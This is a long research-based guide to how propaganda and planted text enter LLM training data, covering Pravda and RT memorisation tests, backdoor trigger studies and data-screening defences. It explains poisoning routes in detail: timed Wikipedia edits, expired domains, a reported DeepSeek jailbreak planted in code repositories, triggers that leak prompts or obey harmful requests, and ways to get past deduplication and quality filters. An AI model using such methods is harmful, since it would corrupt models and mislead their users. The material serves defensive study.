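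Forty thousand pages are few compared with the roughly two billion in a single monthly crawl, but they could be a large share of what the archive holds on a narrow subject, such as one invented phone call. DFRLab predicts the pages will "almost certainly" skew future models on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. That is possible, but the audit counted pages in an archive that developers filter heavily before training on it.

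#### Testing what a model has memorised

DFRLab tested whether Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base had memorised propaganda. The researchers gave the model the opening sentence of an article and checked whether it continued with the rest. They chose a base model because post-training can hide what a chatbot has memorised.

The clearest result came from a January 2023 article in which RT, the Russian state broadcaster, promoted a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl archived the article at least 17 times in 2023, and the model reproduced it almost word for word. This is strong evidence that the article was in Meta's training data, though the text may have come from another site that copied it rather than from RT's own.

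The test found no trace of Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, even though Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 pages from one of its sites. Meta's filters may have removed those pages. A model can also learn from an article without being able to reproduce it, particularly if the article appeared only once or twice in the training data. The result shows that models don't necessarily memorise archived pages, but it doesn't establish whether these pages were in the training data.

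Glassbridge, the network of Chinese public relations firms, failed at an earlier step. Its pages load their articles with scripts, so Common Crawl saved the pages without the articles. But the same sites also carried paid press releases as ordinary text, and some of these reached the training data. The model could reproduce, almost verbatim, a release from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN about a documentary on the Iraq War.

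DFRLab could not run the test on the Pravda network because Llama's training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles. The audit's claim that propaganda has already compromised training data therefore has support for RT, but not yet for Pravda. Testing Pravda would require a large base model with more recent training data.

#### Text that spreads beyond its original site

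Llama 3.1 is now an old model, but there is similar evidence from newer ones. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset derived from Common Crawl, with about 730,000 news articles that the Chinese government had scripted or selected. More than 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent, shared long sequences of words with the articles. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 per cent.

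They then gave commercial chatbots the first ten words of distinctive twenty-word phrases from this material. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of them, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the Chinese web. Solomon Messing, who co-wrote the study, later repeated the test on 2026 models and found much higher rates. The increase shows that better filtering has not kept this text out, but it does not mean that developers are letting in more propaganda, because newer models memorise more of everything.

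Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The rest were on other sites, presumably because people had copied or quoted the official text. An audit that counts pages by web address, as DFRLab's did for Pravda, therefore gives a minimum, because it misses every forum post and blog that repeats the same article.

#### Sabotage that reached a training dataset

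Some website owners deliberately feed bad text to AI companies' crawlers. Crawler tarpits trap a crawler in an endless maze of generated pages, while data-poisoning services supply text and code that look normal but contain deliberate errors. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched for the output of such tools at three web addresses disclosed on Reddit. Common Crawl had stored 564 different documents from those addresses. One page from a tarpit called Nepenthes had also entered FineWeb, a public dataset that developers use for pretraining.

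This is a case of actual inclusion, unlike the comment experiment. But one page in 564 is not a survival rate, because Common Crawl captured the tools' pages in six crawls during 2026, and a dataset built before those crawls could not contain the copies.

Zhang and colleagues collected output from Poison Fountain, a data-poisoning service, to see what filters would do with more of this material. Reviewers found errors in 66.5 per cent of a sample of its code, but 93.6 per cent of the code passed the published filters for StarCoder2, a model that writes software, compared with 95.0 per cent of ordinary code from GitHub. Most of the tarpit text failed the filters for ordinary web pages, but most of it passed after the researchers made a trivial change to its formatting. Like Olmo 3's filters, these filters do not check whether the content is correct. However, StarCoder2's developers took code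 from public repositories, so a saboteur would have to upload the bad code there first.

### Two older routes and what has changed

In 2023 the main worry was that attackers could target particular datasets with near certainty. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described two ways to do this.

The first attack used expired web domains. Many image datasets were only lists of web addresses with captions, and users had to download the pictures themselves. When a domain on the list expired, anyone could buy it and put different pictures at the old addresses. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01 per cent of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two datasets with hundreds of millions of images each. The researchers bought some of these domains, served error messages instead of pictures, and in six months logged more than 800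 downloads that they could have poisoned. They checked two datasets for signs of an earlier attack of this kind and found none.

After researchers warned them, the maintainers of six datasets added a digital fingerprint for each image, so that a user's software can reject a picture that has changed. The software also rejects pictures with harmless changes, such as those a website has resized or recompressed. In one dataset of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original fingerprints.

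This route was always less useful against text taken from Common Crawl, which stores the pages themselves, because buying a domain after the crawl does not change the stored copies. Olmo 3's developers worked from those copies. The domain's new owner could still publish new pages there and wait for the next crawl.

The second route was a well-timed edit to Wikipedia. Volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots, and a false edit that is live when its article is copied stays in the snapshot after volunteers undo it. The snapshot software copied articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could estimate when to edit each one. From past snapshots and editing records, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have placed text in the snapshot copies of 6.5 per cent of English articles. They made no edits, and they expected bans and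 limits on rapid editing to keep a real attacker well below that figure.

Carlini and colleagues told Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, about the weakness, and Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged it. The proposed remedies were to process articles in random order or to hold each snapshot back until editors had time to correct it. Carlini and colleagues do not report whether Wikimedia adopted either.

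Wikipedia's share of English training data has fallen sharply. It supplied over 75 per cent of the words used to train BERT, an influential language model from 2018. In Olmo 3's training mix, Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks account for 0.04 per cent of tokens, according to Ettinger and colleagues, and the copy dates from March 2023. An edit timed for this month's snapshot would not reach a developer still using that copy.

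The risk is often greater in languages other than English. Carlini and colleagues found that 22 of the 35 other Wikipedias they examined were easier to poison than the English one. Their median estimate was that 8.2 per cent of articles could be poisoned, and the highest was 25.3 per cent. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy and change less between snapshots, which makes it easier to predict when each article will be copied. Multilingual datasets also tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia, because less other text is available.

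### Why small languages are most exposed

The same number of planted pages changes the make-up of a small corpus much more than that of a large one. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) gives the best measure of this so far. It reports 118 million state media articles in 114 languages across FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart, FineWeb-2. Both datasets had already been filtered, so the count includes only articles that survived filtering.

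State media are not planted text in the way that Pravda's articles may be, since most exist for human audiences. They do show how much of a language's web text a few determined publishers can supply. The last column below gives the number of pages equal to 1 per cent of each language's total:

| Language | Pages in FineWeb-2 | Share from state media | 1% of pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 166,000 | 17.8% | 1,660 |
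| Turkmen | 238,000 | 8.3% | 2,380 |
| Belarusian | 2.1 million | 7.8% | 21,000 |
| Russian | 699 million | 1.0% | 7 million |

Russia's state media publish far more in Russian than anyone publishes in Uyghur, but the rest of the text written in Russian dilutes their output. A campaign in Uyghur would have little other text to dilute it. If it got 40,000 pages into the Uyghur collection, as many as Common Crawl holds from Pravda's English site, they would make up almost a fifth of the collection.

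A high share of state media is not always a sign of propaganda, because the study counts public broadcasters with editorial independence as state media. These broadcasters supply all of the 6.8 per cent found in Māori. The label "controlled" also doesn't show which government is in control. Since 2025 it has covered the US agency that runs Voice of America and Radio Free Asia, so a controlled outlet writing in Uyghur is not necessarily Chinese. The totals are probably too low, because Li and colleagues counted by web address and so missed copies on other sites, the problem that Waight and colleagues found in Chinese.

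English has much more text to dilute a campaign, but controlled outlets' share of English state media pages rose from 39 per cent in 2013 to 93 per cent in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute a sharp rise from 2024 onward to publishers opting out of crawlers. Pages from independent broadcasters fell several-fold, while pages from controlled outlets changed far less. The shares are based on the 2025 labels for every year, but the 2022 labels give a similar rise, from 33 to 82 per cent. State media as a whole made up only about 0.2 per cent of English pages in 2025, so the shift matters mainly for subjects that few other outlets cover.

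A developer should therefore estimate a campaign's share separately for each language and subject. In the smallest languages that the Pravda network uses, a few thousand surviving pages could outnumber all the corpus's other pages about the war in Ukraine.

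## Estimate how much planted text changes a model

The effect of planted text depends heavily on the campaign's aim. A few hundred documents can train a model to react to a phrase that appears nowhere else. Changing what a chatbot says about a subject that many other pages cover looks much harder, partly because post-training can undo most of the change. People often confuse these two aims, so a defender who hears that 250 documents can poison a model needs to know which one the figure refers to.

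### Triggers and beliefs

Suppose an attacker plants a trigger by publishing 300 pages in which nonsense always follows the invented word "velmorant". No other page contains the word, so everything the model learns about it comes from those 300 pages. Adding a billion pages about cooking and football would not contradict what the model learned from them.

Suppose the same person publishes 300 pages claiming that a country has withdrawn its measles vaccine. The model also learns from pages by clinics, newspapers and parents' forums that describe children getting the vaccine, so the planted pages are a small part of the evidence. To change a model's answers, a campaign has to outweigh the competing text or choose a subject that has little of it.

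A trigger phrase affects the model's output only when the input contains it, but a change in the model's beliefs affects anyone who asks about the subject. To use a trigger, the attacker has to type the phrase or get it into something the model reads. The Pravda network and Israel's contractors publish articles to argue for a position, so the evidence on beliefs is the better guide to what they might achieve.

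### How many documents a trigger needs

Early experiments measured planted text as a share of the corpus. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, with a simulated attacker controlling 0.1 per cent of the tokens. Several of the attacks worked. But 0.1 per cent of a corpus the size of Olmo 3's would be nearly six billion tokens. If success depended on this share, large models would be safer than small ones, because an attacker would have to write far more text.

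Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 6 billion and 260 billion tokens. Each corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 planted documents. Each planted document consisted of up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. The documents were meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

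To check, the researchers gave each model the openings of ordinary documents, with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity (unpredictability) of what it wrote next. A rise of more than 50 with the trigger meant that the writing had visibly broken down. With 250 planted documents, the rise passed 200 in models of every size. With 100, the attack failed. The largest model was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, but the trigger worked just as well on it. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 per cent of that model's corpus.

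Souly and colleagues also trained Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, to switch from English to German after a trigger, starting from a checkpoint halfway through its original training. Success again depended on the number of planted samples and hardly at all on their share of the training data. The samples worked less well when many of them fell in the same batch, the group of texts that a model processes before each adjustment of its parameters. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour. A real campaign's pages would probably be scattered through the corpus, which would help the attacker.

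Gibberish is about the simplest behaviour anyone could plant. Anthropic, which took part in the research, illustrates the danger with a trigger that makes a model leak sensitive data, but the experiments did not test such a trigger. Souly and colleagues leave open whether planting complicated behaviours takes more documents. They also did not test opinions, so their result is not evidence that 250 articles about Ukraine would change what a chatbot says about the war.

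The largest model tested also had only 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens. Olmo 3's corpus is more than twenty times larger. Banerjee and Aarne think the findings suggest that a small number of documents can poison a model of any size. The lack of any trend between 600 million and 13 billion parameters makes this plausible for somewhat larger models, but these experiments can't be used to calculate a figure for today's leading models.

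### Whether a trigger survives post-training

A trigger matters to the public only if it still works in the finished chatbot. Souly and colleagues did not post-train their pretrained models, but they found that further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the German trigger, at a speed that varied with how they had planted it. The effect of text planted early in training may therefore fade.

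Zhang and colleagues had tested survival directly a year earlier. They planted text for four purposes, each in separate models:

- to produce gibberish after a trigger
- to repeat the private instructions in a prompt after a trigger
- to obey harmful requests after a trigger
- to favour one product over another, or a false fact over a true one, with no trigger at all

They then post-trained the models in two steps, first on examples of good answers and then on pairs of better and worse ones. The gibberish, the leaked instructions and the changed preferences all survived measurably. The gibberish trigger worked on up to 100 per cent of prompts, and it still worked when planted text made up only 0.001 per cent of the corpus. The jailbreak did not survive ordinary safety training. The poisoned models were then no less safe than clean ones, although the trigger often made their writing incoherent.

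One likely reason is that safety training directly trains a model to refuse harmful requests, which works against the planted behaviour. Ordinary post-training doesn't address responding to a meaningless phrase with nonsense, so it doesn't remove that behaviour.

Attackers do better if they can plant examples in the post-training data. Souly and colleagues used such examples to teach Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo to obey harmful requests after a trigger. Success again depended on the number of planted examples, even when the researchers raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. But few outsiders can add examples to this data.

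In the one reported case outside the laboratory, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, according to Banerjee and Aarne. In 2025, users could reportedly bypass the model's safeguards as a result. If this is right, a single person achieved in a commercial model what failed in the 2024 experiment. However, Banerjee and Aarne rely on an account that Pliny co-wrote. To confirm the claim, an investigator would need to find the text in DeepSeek's training data, and rule out both that the model had found the text through a web search and that the same prompt would have worked without the planted text.

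The pretraining experiments described so far tested only what a model writes. Many models now also work as agents that run programs, send messages or change files. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) examines whether text planted before pretraining can still make an agent take a harmful action after all of its training. A harmful action matters more than gibberish to a ministry that lets a model act on its files.

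### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

Extra clean text did not weaken the gibberish trigger, and under some conditions it can make a trigger stronger. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) showed the second effect by fine-tuning small open models, which means training finished models further on a small dataset. One experiment used 600 requests from a user called Michael for the name of a bird, each answered with an obsolete name from a book published in 1838. After training on these examples alone, Qwen3-8B wrote like someone from the nineteenth century in 8.1 per cent of its answers to Michael's questions on other subjects.

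The researchers then added 20,000 similar requests from users called James and Alice, with answers from the same book that people still use today. The planted examples stayed the same, but the figure for Michael rose to 71.9 per cent, while it stayed low for other names.

This happened because every planted example contained both a question about birds and the name Michael, so training could link old-fashioned language to either one. Linking it to bird questions was easier because they play no part in ordinary conversation. The clean examples showed bird questions answered without the obsolete names, which left Michael as the best predictor of old-fashioned language.

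Clarke and colleagues express this in a formula for L, the fraction of the planted trait that appears when someone uses the trigger:

L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n))

In this formula, p is the number of planted examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the planted ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how hard it is to train the model to link the trait to the task (a) and to the trigger (c). With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, planting 5,000 examples alone gives L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 0.76. If the clean examples are unrelated, q is 0 and L stays at 0.03.

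In a real experiment of that size, the planted examples were lists of numbers written by a model instructed to answer in German. Models trained only on these lists never answered Michael in German, but models trained on them plus 100,000 clean lists did so 72 per cent of the time.

These experiments used models of 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, and Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining. The effect also depends on the type of clean data. General instructions and answers had no effect in the bird experiment, and most of a web corpus would be unrelated to any particular set of planted pages. But the effect could matter for planted question-and-answer posts, which would sit among many honest posts in the same form. So if a developer trains a small model on a suspicious batch of data and sees no change, the batch could still be harmful when combined with the rest of the training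 data.

### How far planted text shifts a preference

After their study of comments, Graf and colleagues trained models to test whether such comments could change a model's preferences. They compared Citroën with Renault, Boeing with Airbus, and Pfizer with Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 short questions with answers that favoured one brand, such as one claiming that Citroën cars handle rough roads better. They mixed 40 of these into the pretraining corpus, repeating them until they made up 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1 per cent of its tokens, and kept the other 20 for testing.

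The test compared two answers that were identical except for the order of the brand names. A model's score was how often it gave the higher probability to the answer favouring the planted brand, so 50 per cent would mean no preference. Models trained only on clean text scored between 51 and 57 per cent. The table shows how many percentage points the planted text added, compared with a clean model of the same size:

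| Parameters | Base model, 0.001% planted | Base model, 0.01% planted | Base model, 0.1% planted | After post-training, 0.1% planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +16.0 | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +17.6 | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 | +2.6 |

Planting text at the highest rate raised the preference by 19.0 points in the largest base model. Post-training on ordinary chat and safety examples, none of which mentioned the planted claims, cut the rise to 2.6 points. The smallest model kept about 40 per cent of the effect after post-training, while the two largest kept less than 15 per cent.

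These figures are for text laid out as a conversation between a user and an assistant, which a filter could easily spot. When Graf and colleagues removed the labels to make the text read more like an ordinary comment, the largest base model still shifted by 18.2 points, but none of that shift remained after post-training. Post-training therefore removed the effect most completely for the format that would best escape a filter.

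#### Amount or share

The figures for base models also help to show whether a belief depends on the amount of planted text or its share of the corpus. Each model was trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the same share meant more planted text for a larger model. The 65-million-parameter model at 0.01 per cent was trained on about 260,000 planted tokens, and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.001 per cent on about 284,000. Their preferences rose by 9.5 and 11.1 points, although the larger model was trained on about eleven times as much clean text.

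For these brands, the amount of planted text seems to matter more than its share of the training data, as it does for triggers. But larger models may learn more from each example, which would hide some of the effect of dilution. The clean models also had almost no preference to begin with, so the experiment doesn't show how much text it would take to overturn a belief that the rest of the corpus strongly supports.

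Shifting even an easy preference in a finished model took a lot of planted text. At the lowest rate, the 1.3-billion-parameter model was trained on about 520,000 planted tokens, somewhat more than the 420,000 that made a 13-billion-parameter model write gibberish. This raised the preference by 11.2 points in the base model and 2.3 points after post-training. 520,000 tokens is roughly 10,000 comments. If each successful comment had a 4 per cent chance of entering the training data, an attacker would have to post about 250,000.

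#### Evidence that false facts can survive

The 2024 experiment gives more reason for concern. Zhang and colleagues planted 50 false factual comparisons and 50 product comparisons, using 0.1 per cent of the corpus, or 100 million tokens. After post-training, models of up to 7 billion parameters still favoured the planted answers more than models trained without the planted text did. The 7-billion-parameter model wrote that Texas was slightly smaller than California and gave invented areas for both. Many web pages give the correct figures, so competing text does not always protect a model.

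The two studies therefore differ on how much of a changed belief survives post-training. The amount of planted text does not explain the difference, because Graf and colleagues used as many as 52 million tokens on a single pair of brands. The cause may be model size or the post-training, which used different data in each study and had only one step in the later one. A developer should not assume that its own post-training will remove a slant because post-training did so in a model with 1.3 billion parameters.

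### What state media has already changed

Pretraining is so expensive that these experiments used small models. Waight and colleagues instead started with a huge body of existing slanted text and looked for its influence in commercial chatbots. Their first five studies concern China, and the sixth covers 37 other countries.

The first study found the matches described earlier between Chinese web data and news the government had scripted or selected. There were about 41 matching documents for every document from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Documents about football and the weather matched at roughly the average rate, while those about political leaders and institutions matched far more often.

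The second study, the phrase-completion test, showed that this material was probably in the training data of commercial models. But a model can complete a party slogan without adopting its view, and may still explain the slogan critically.

#### Adding state media to a model

The third study tested whether the text changes a model's answers. The researchers took Llama 2 13B, an open model trained on very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining with up to 64,000 Chinese documents. They trained one version on news scripted by the state, a second on other news from state-controlled media on similar subjects, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. They then gave all the versions the same post-training in English. For 144 questions about China, they used GPT-4o to compare each version's answers with those of the original model given only the post-training.

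After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80 per cent of the time. The other two sets of text also made answers more favourable, but by less. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it was, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country. The effect was strongest in Chinese and spread to Japanese and, more weakly, to Korean, which share some written characters with Chinese.

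The 80 per cent figure measures how often an answer was more favourable, not how much more favourable it was. The model was also trained on the state's articles last, and Waight and colleagues warn that text probably has more influence on a model when it comes late in training. A commercial developer would mix the same articles into trillions of other tokens. The study shows that such text can shift a model's answers and that the shift can survive light post-training, but it does not estimate how many articles it would take to shift ChatGPT's answers.

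#### Comparing languages

The researchers could not retrain commercial models, so their fourth study compared the models' answers in Chinese and English. A model draws more on Chinese text when someone writes to it in Chinese. If state media has influenced it, it should answer the same question more favourably in Chinese than in English.

The researchers put political questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages and translated the answers so that judges could not tell which language each question had been asked in. Nine research assistants chose the answer more favourable to the country or leader concerned. They picked the answer to the Chinese-language question 75.3 per cent of the time for questions about China and 52.8 per cent of the time, about what guessing would give, for questions about other subjects. With an AI model as judge, the figures for China ranged from 68.8 per cent for Claude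 Sonnet to 88.2 per cent for Claude Opus. The larger model from each company showed the bigger gap.

The fifth study repeated the test with questions that real people had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites. All the questions mentioned Xi Jinping or the Chinese Communist Party. The models again answered more favourably in Chinese, so the pattern does not depend on how the researchers worded their questions.

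A gap between languages could have causes other than state media. People writing in Chinese may be more favourable to China for unrelated reasons, and English-language coverage may be unusually critical. The third study helps separate these causes from the effect of state media, because scripted news moved the model further than other Chinese text did. But the study can't show how much of the gap in a commercial model comes from that news.

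The sixth study looked for the same pattern across 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of their main language, such as Vietnam, Hungary and Norway. The researchers asked GPT and Claude models about each country's leaders and institutions in English and in the national language. In countries with less press freedom, answers tended to be more favourable to the government in the national language than in English. In countries with the most press freedom, the answers differed little or were less favourable in the national language.

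This result is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways. But the pattern remained when the researchers used Spanish or Chinese instead of English for comparison, and it did not appear when they asked about the United States or China in the same languages. It also held when they repeated the audit on 2026 models with 38 countries. The correlation between press freedom and favourable answers in that audit was −0.89, where −1 is the strongest possible negative correlation.

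#### Influence without a plan

Waight and colleagues believe that this influence has so far been indirect and unintentional. Governments wrote the articles for human readers, and developers collected them because they were free and plentiful. The mechanism resembles data poisoning, but it works even when nobody intends to influence a model. In a smaller test, the researchers found signs that official information about vaccine schedules also shapes what models say, which suggests that any institution can have this effect if it publishes enough consistent text.

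The findings show other governments what such text might achieve, which gives them a reason to try it deliberately. But a government has an advantage at home that a foreign campaign lacks. It can censor critical articles as well as publish favourable ones, which reduces the amount of competing text. The Pravda network, for example, cannot delete what Ukrainian newspapers write, however much it publishes about Ukraine.

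### What a campaign lasting years could add

In the experiments, researchers plant text once and train one model, but a real campaign can continue through many crawls and several generations of models. Old pages also remain in Common Crawl's archive, so an article that one developer filters out in 2026 may pass another developer's filters in 2028.

A model is more likely to memorise a text that is repeated in its training data, which may be why Llama 3.1 could reproduce the RT article about biological laboratories. Removing duplicates limits memorisation, but a campaign can repeat the same phrases and claims in articles that otherwise differ. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it publishes a great deal, words its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is used mainly in one country and has little other training data.

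How widely other sites copy a text may matter more than how often it is repeated. Most of the matching Chinese documents were copies on other people's sites. Once bloggers, forum users and local newspapers copy an official phrase, blocking the original site no longer removes it from the training data. The phrase also appears in many settings, as it would if independent writers had reached the same view.

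Chatbots could add to this. In a sample of political requests that Chinese-speaking users sent to ChatGPT, half asked it to write something, often a school essay or a document for work. If users post these texts online, a slant the model learned from state media could enter the next training corpus under the names of ordinary people. Waight and colleagues did not measure whether this happens.

The known campaigns are still small by these standards. Even after cleaning, the Chinese data contained nearly eighty times as many matching documents as unfiltered Common Crawl held from Pravda's English site.

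### What remains untested

None of these studies planted realistic political articles in a large model's pretraining data, gave the model the full post-training of a commercial chatbot and then measured its opinions. Nor did any compare a commercial model with an otherwise identical one trained without state media. There is therefore no estimate of how many planted documents it takes to change a model's beliefs, as there is for triggers (250). The number would probably vary by subject, because the amount of competing text does.

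Developers can start to fill this gap. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers plant harmless backdoors at different rates in their large training runs and check which ones still work at the end. A developer could test beliefs similarly in a research model it doesn't intend to release. For several pairs of rivers, it might plant varying amounts of text claiming that the shorter river is the longer one. Some pairs would be rivers that thousands of pages describe, and others would be rivers that hardly any page mentions. Comparing the results for the famous and obscure rivers would show how much competing text protects against planted claims.

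## Screen and document the data before training

No single filter will find all the text that campaigns plant. A false edit to Wikipedia, a comment under a news story and an article on a Pravda site leave different signs, so a data team needs a separate check for each. The steps below are in roughly the order a team would take them.

### Record where each document came from

A data team should record each document's provenance as soon as it arrives. Banerjee and Aarne recommend storing the web address and the time of collection, then logging every later change, such as the removal of a menu. The team should also record which model wrote any model-generated text. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, includes a principle on documenting data. AI News reports that it requires developers to record the address and collection time of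 public training data.

The team then calculates a fingerprint, or hash, for each file, which is a short string of characters derived from the file's contents. Changing even one comma in the file produces a different string, so the team can detect alterations by storing the fingerprints when the files arrive and recalculating them before training. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and other American, Australian, British and New Zealand agencies, recommends keeping the records in a signed ledger that people can add to but not rewrite. If the ledger fails its check at the start of a training run, the team should stop and audit the data.

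Fingerprints protect against an intruder or employee who swaps files, and against the expired-domain attack on image datasets. They don't protect against the Pravda network, which has no need to change its articles after a crawler collects them. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, a March 2026 guide from New Zealand's cybersecurity centre and its allies, points out that a fingerprint shows only that data matches what the source published, so it can't reveal changes made before publication.

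Once researchers expose a propaganda campaign, the team can use the records to find its pages by web address and date. The main drawbacks are extra storage and slower work, and Banerjee and Aarne warn that such burdens discourage companies from adopting these measures.

### Compare copies of a page and delay collection

The NSA endorses both remedies that Carlini and colleagues suggested against timed edits to Wikipedia: copying articles in random order, and holding back each snapshot until editors have reviewed the changes.

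A developer could get similar protection by comparing two snapshots taken a month apart and keeping only the sentences that appear in both. The model would then miss genuine recent changes, such as a new vaccine schedule. All these methods also depend on an editor noticing the problem. The NSA concedes that they work less well against subtle edits that look valid to a human reviewer.

Graf and colleagues also suggest comparing copies of ordinary web pages and flagging those that gained comments between crawls. For example, a 2019 article about gardening that gains three comments about Ukraine in 2026 would be worth reviewing. They have not tested the idea, and it would produce many false alarms because honest readers also comment on old articles. Many pages have no earlier copy to compare, since about a third of the pages in Common Crawl's August 2026 crawl were at new addresses. The check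 would also miss campaigns that own their websites and can leave an article up for years.

### Treat reader comments separately

Planted comments get through because filters score the whole page. Graf and colleagues propose extraction software that detects the comment section and either deletes it or filters it separately and more strictly. This looks practical because a few platforms, such as WordPress, account for a large share of the pages with comments, so a developer could start with those platforms.

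At the rates in Graf and colleagues' simulation, an attacker needs roughly 6,300 comments to get 250 documents into the corpus. If the new software removed 90% of planted comments, the attacker would need about 63,000. The second figure is only illustrative, because Graf and colleagues did not build the software.

Deleting comments also removes honest writing, such as corrections to articles and informal writing that may be valuable in a language with little other everyday text online. Forums are even harder to screen this way because users' posts are the main text. Deleting every post from a site where programmers help one another, for example, would remove the answers.

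Graf and colleagues also suggest a gentler option, which is to give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. An organised campaign could get around this by opening accounts. Neither measure affects sponsored articles or a campaign's own websites.

### Find copies that pose as independent sources

When many sites carry the same article, one source can look like several. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes how Tilde, a Latvian company, looked for such copies while building a language model for 34 European languages. Its program, Onion, splits each paragraph into overlapping five-word sequences and marks the paragraph as a duplicate if more than half of them have appeared before. If more than half of a document's paragraphs are duplicates, Onion marks the whole document as a duplicate.

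This catches lazy copying but not rewriting. A paragraph of 100 words contains 96 five-word sequences, and changing one word alters up to five of them. Changing about ten well-spaced words brings the paragraph below the threshold, and a chatbot can do that in seconds. Translation also defeats the method. The Pravda network published its story about Zelenskyy's phone call in eleven languages, and the translations would share almost no five-word sequences.

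Comparing every piece of text with every other piece also takes a lot of computing. Bergmanis and colleagues had too much English text to run Onion on it, so they relied on the deduplication the datasets' creators had already done.

Removing duplicates still leaves one copy of a false story. Recording which sites published the same text can help the team find networks of related sites. If forty sites publish the same hundred articles within an hour of one another, they may belong to one network, and some may not be on any blocklist. A person has to check, because newspapers that print the same news agency's reports show a similar pattern.

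This check matters even more if the team follows the NSA's advice to rely on agreement between websites. The NSA, for example, suggests trusting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many sites, because an attacker would have to control many of them. But the Pravda network has more than 150 sites, so a team that counted sites would treat the invented phone call as well confirmed. The team should count separate owners instead, though the count will still be wrong when operators hide who owns their sites.

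### Block known sites, then read a sample

Filtering software can use a domain list to discard every page from certain websites. This takes little effort and immediately blocks the known Pravda sites, but the NSA calls judgements about which domains to trust "ad-hoc and insufficient". A publisher can move to a new address, and other people can copy the articles onto sites that nobody would block, as they did with most of the Chinese state news that Waight and colleagues traced. A developer could search for the text itself, as those researchers did, but would also catch critical reports that quote a speech at length.

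Someone should then read part of the remaining data. Bergmanis and colleagues examined the 300 most common domains in each language. This is a good way to find large unwanted sites, but it can miss a campaign that uses many small ones.

Reading random documents from the whole corpus is an inefficient way to find campaign material. If one document in a thousand comes from a campaign, someone who reads 300 will find no campaign material about three times in four. But if one in twenty Romanian documents about the war in Ukraine comes from the campaign, reading 60 of those gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one campaign document. The developer has to pay people who know the language and the subject, and even they may not recognise careful work like the Hanover Institute's reports.

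Banerjee and Aarne show why screening cannot guarantee a clean corpus. They assume that 250 planted documents are enough to create a backdoor even in a very large model, which goes beyond what the experiments tested. If a filter catches 99.9 per cent of planted documents, the attacker has to plant 250,000 for 250 to survive. Those 250,000 would make up only about 0.0003 per cent of a corpus of 100 trillion tokens. A stricter filter would also remove more honest text, and wrongly discarding 1 per cent of that corpus would mean losing a trillion tokens.

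They also recommend planting known bad samples to check that the filters still catch them. If the samples get through, someone may have tampered with the filters. Passing this test shows only that the filters work on familiar material. Banerjee and Aarne cite a technique called Phantom Transfer, whose planted data evades even defenders who know exactly what the attack is trying to do.

### How TildeOpen filtered Russian propaganda

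Tilde's work on TildeOpen is the clearest public example of a developer removing state propaganda from training data. Tilde trained the 30-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens, mostly from existing web datasets such as FineWeb-2 and CulturaX. As far as Bergmanis and colleagues know, nobody had filtered training data in this way before.

Bergmanis and colleagues first applied domain lists in every language. The lists covered websites under EU sanctions, the Pravda network, and sites that Latvia's media regulator had restricted. The researchers regard this step as a legal obligation, not an editorial choice.

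The remaining Russian text still contained strongly anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian material, so they sorted the Russian documents into 200 clusters. They used Latent Dirichlet Allocation, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. For example, documents containing "missile", "brigade" and "front" might end up in the same cluster. They then deleted the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, which removed about 5 per cent of the Russian documents.

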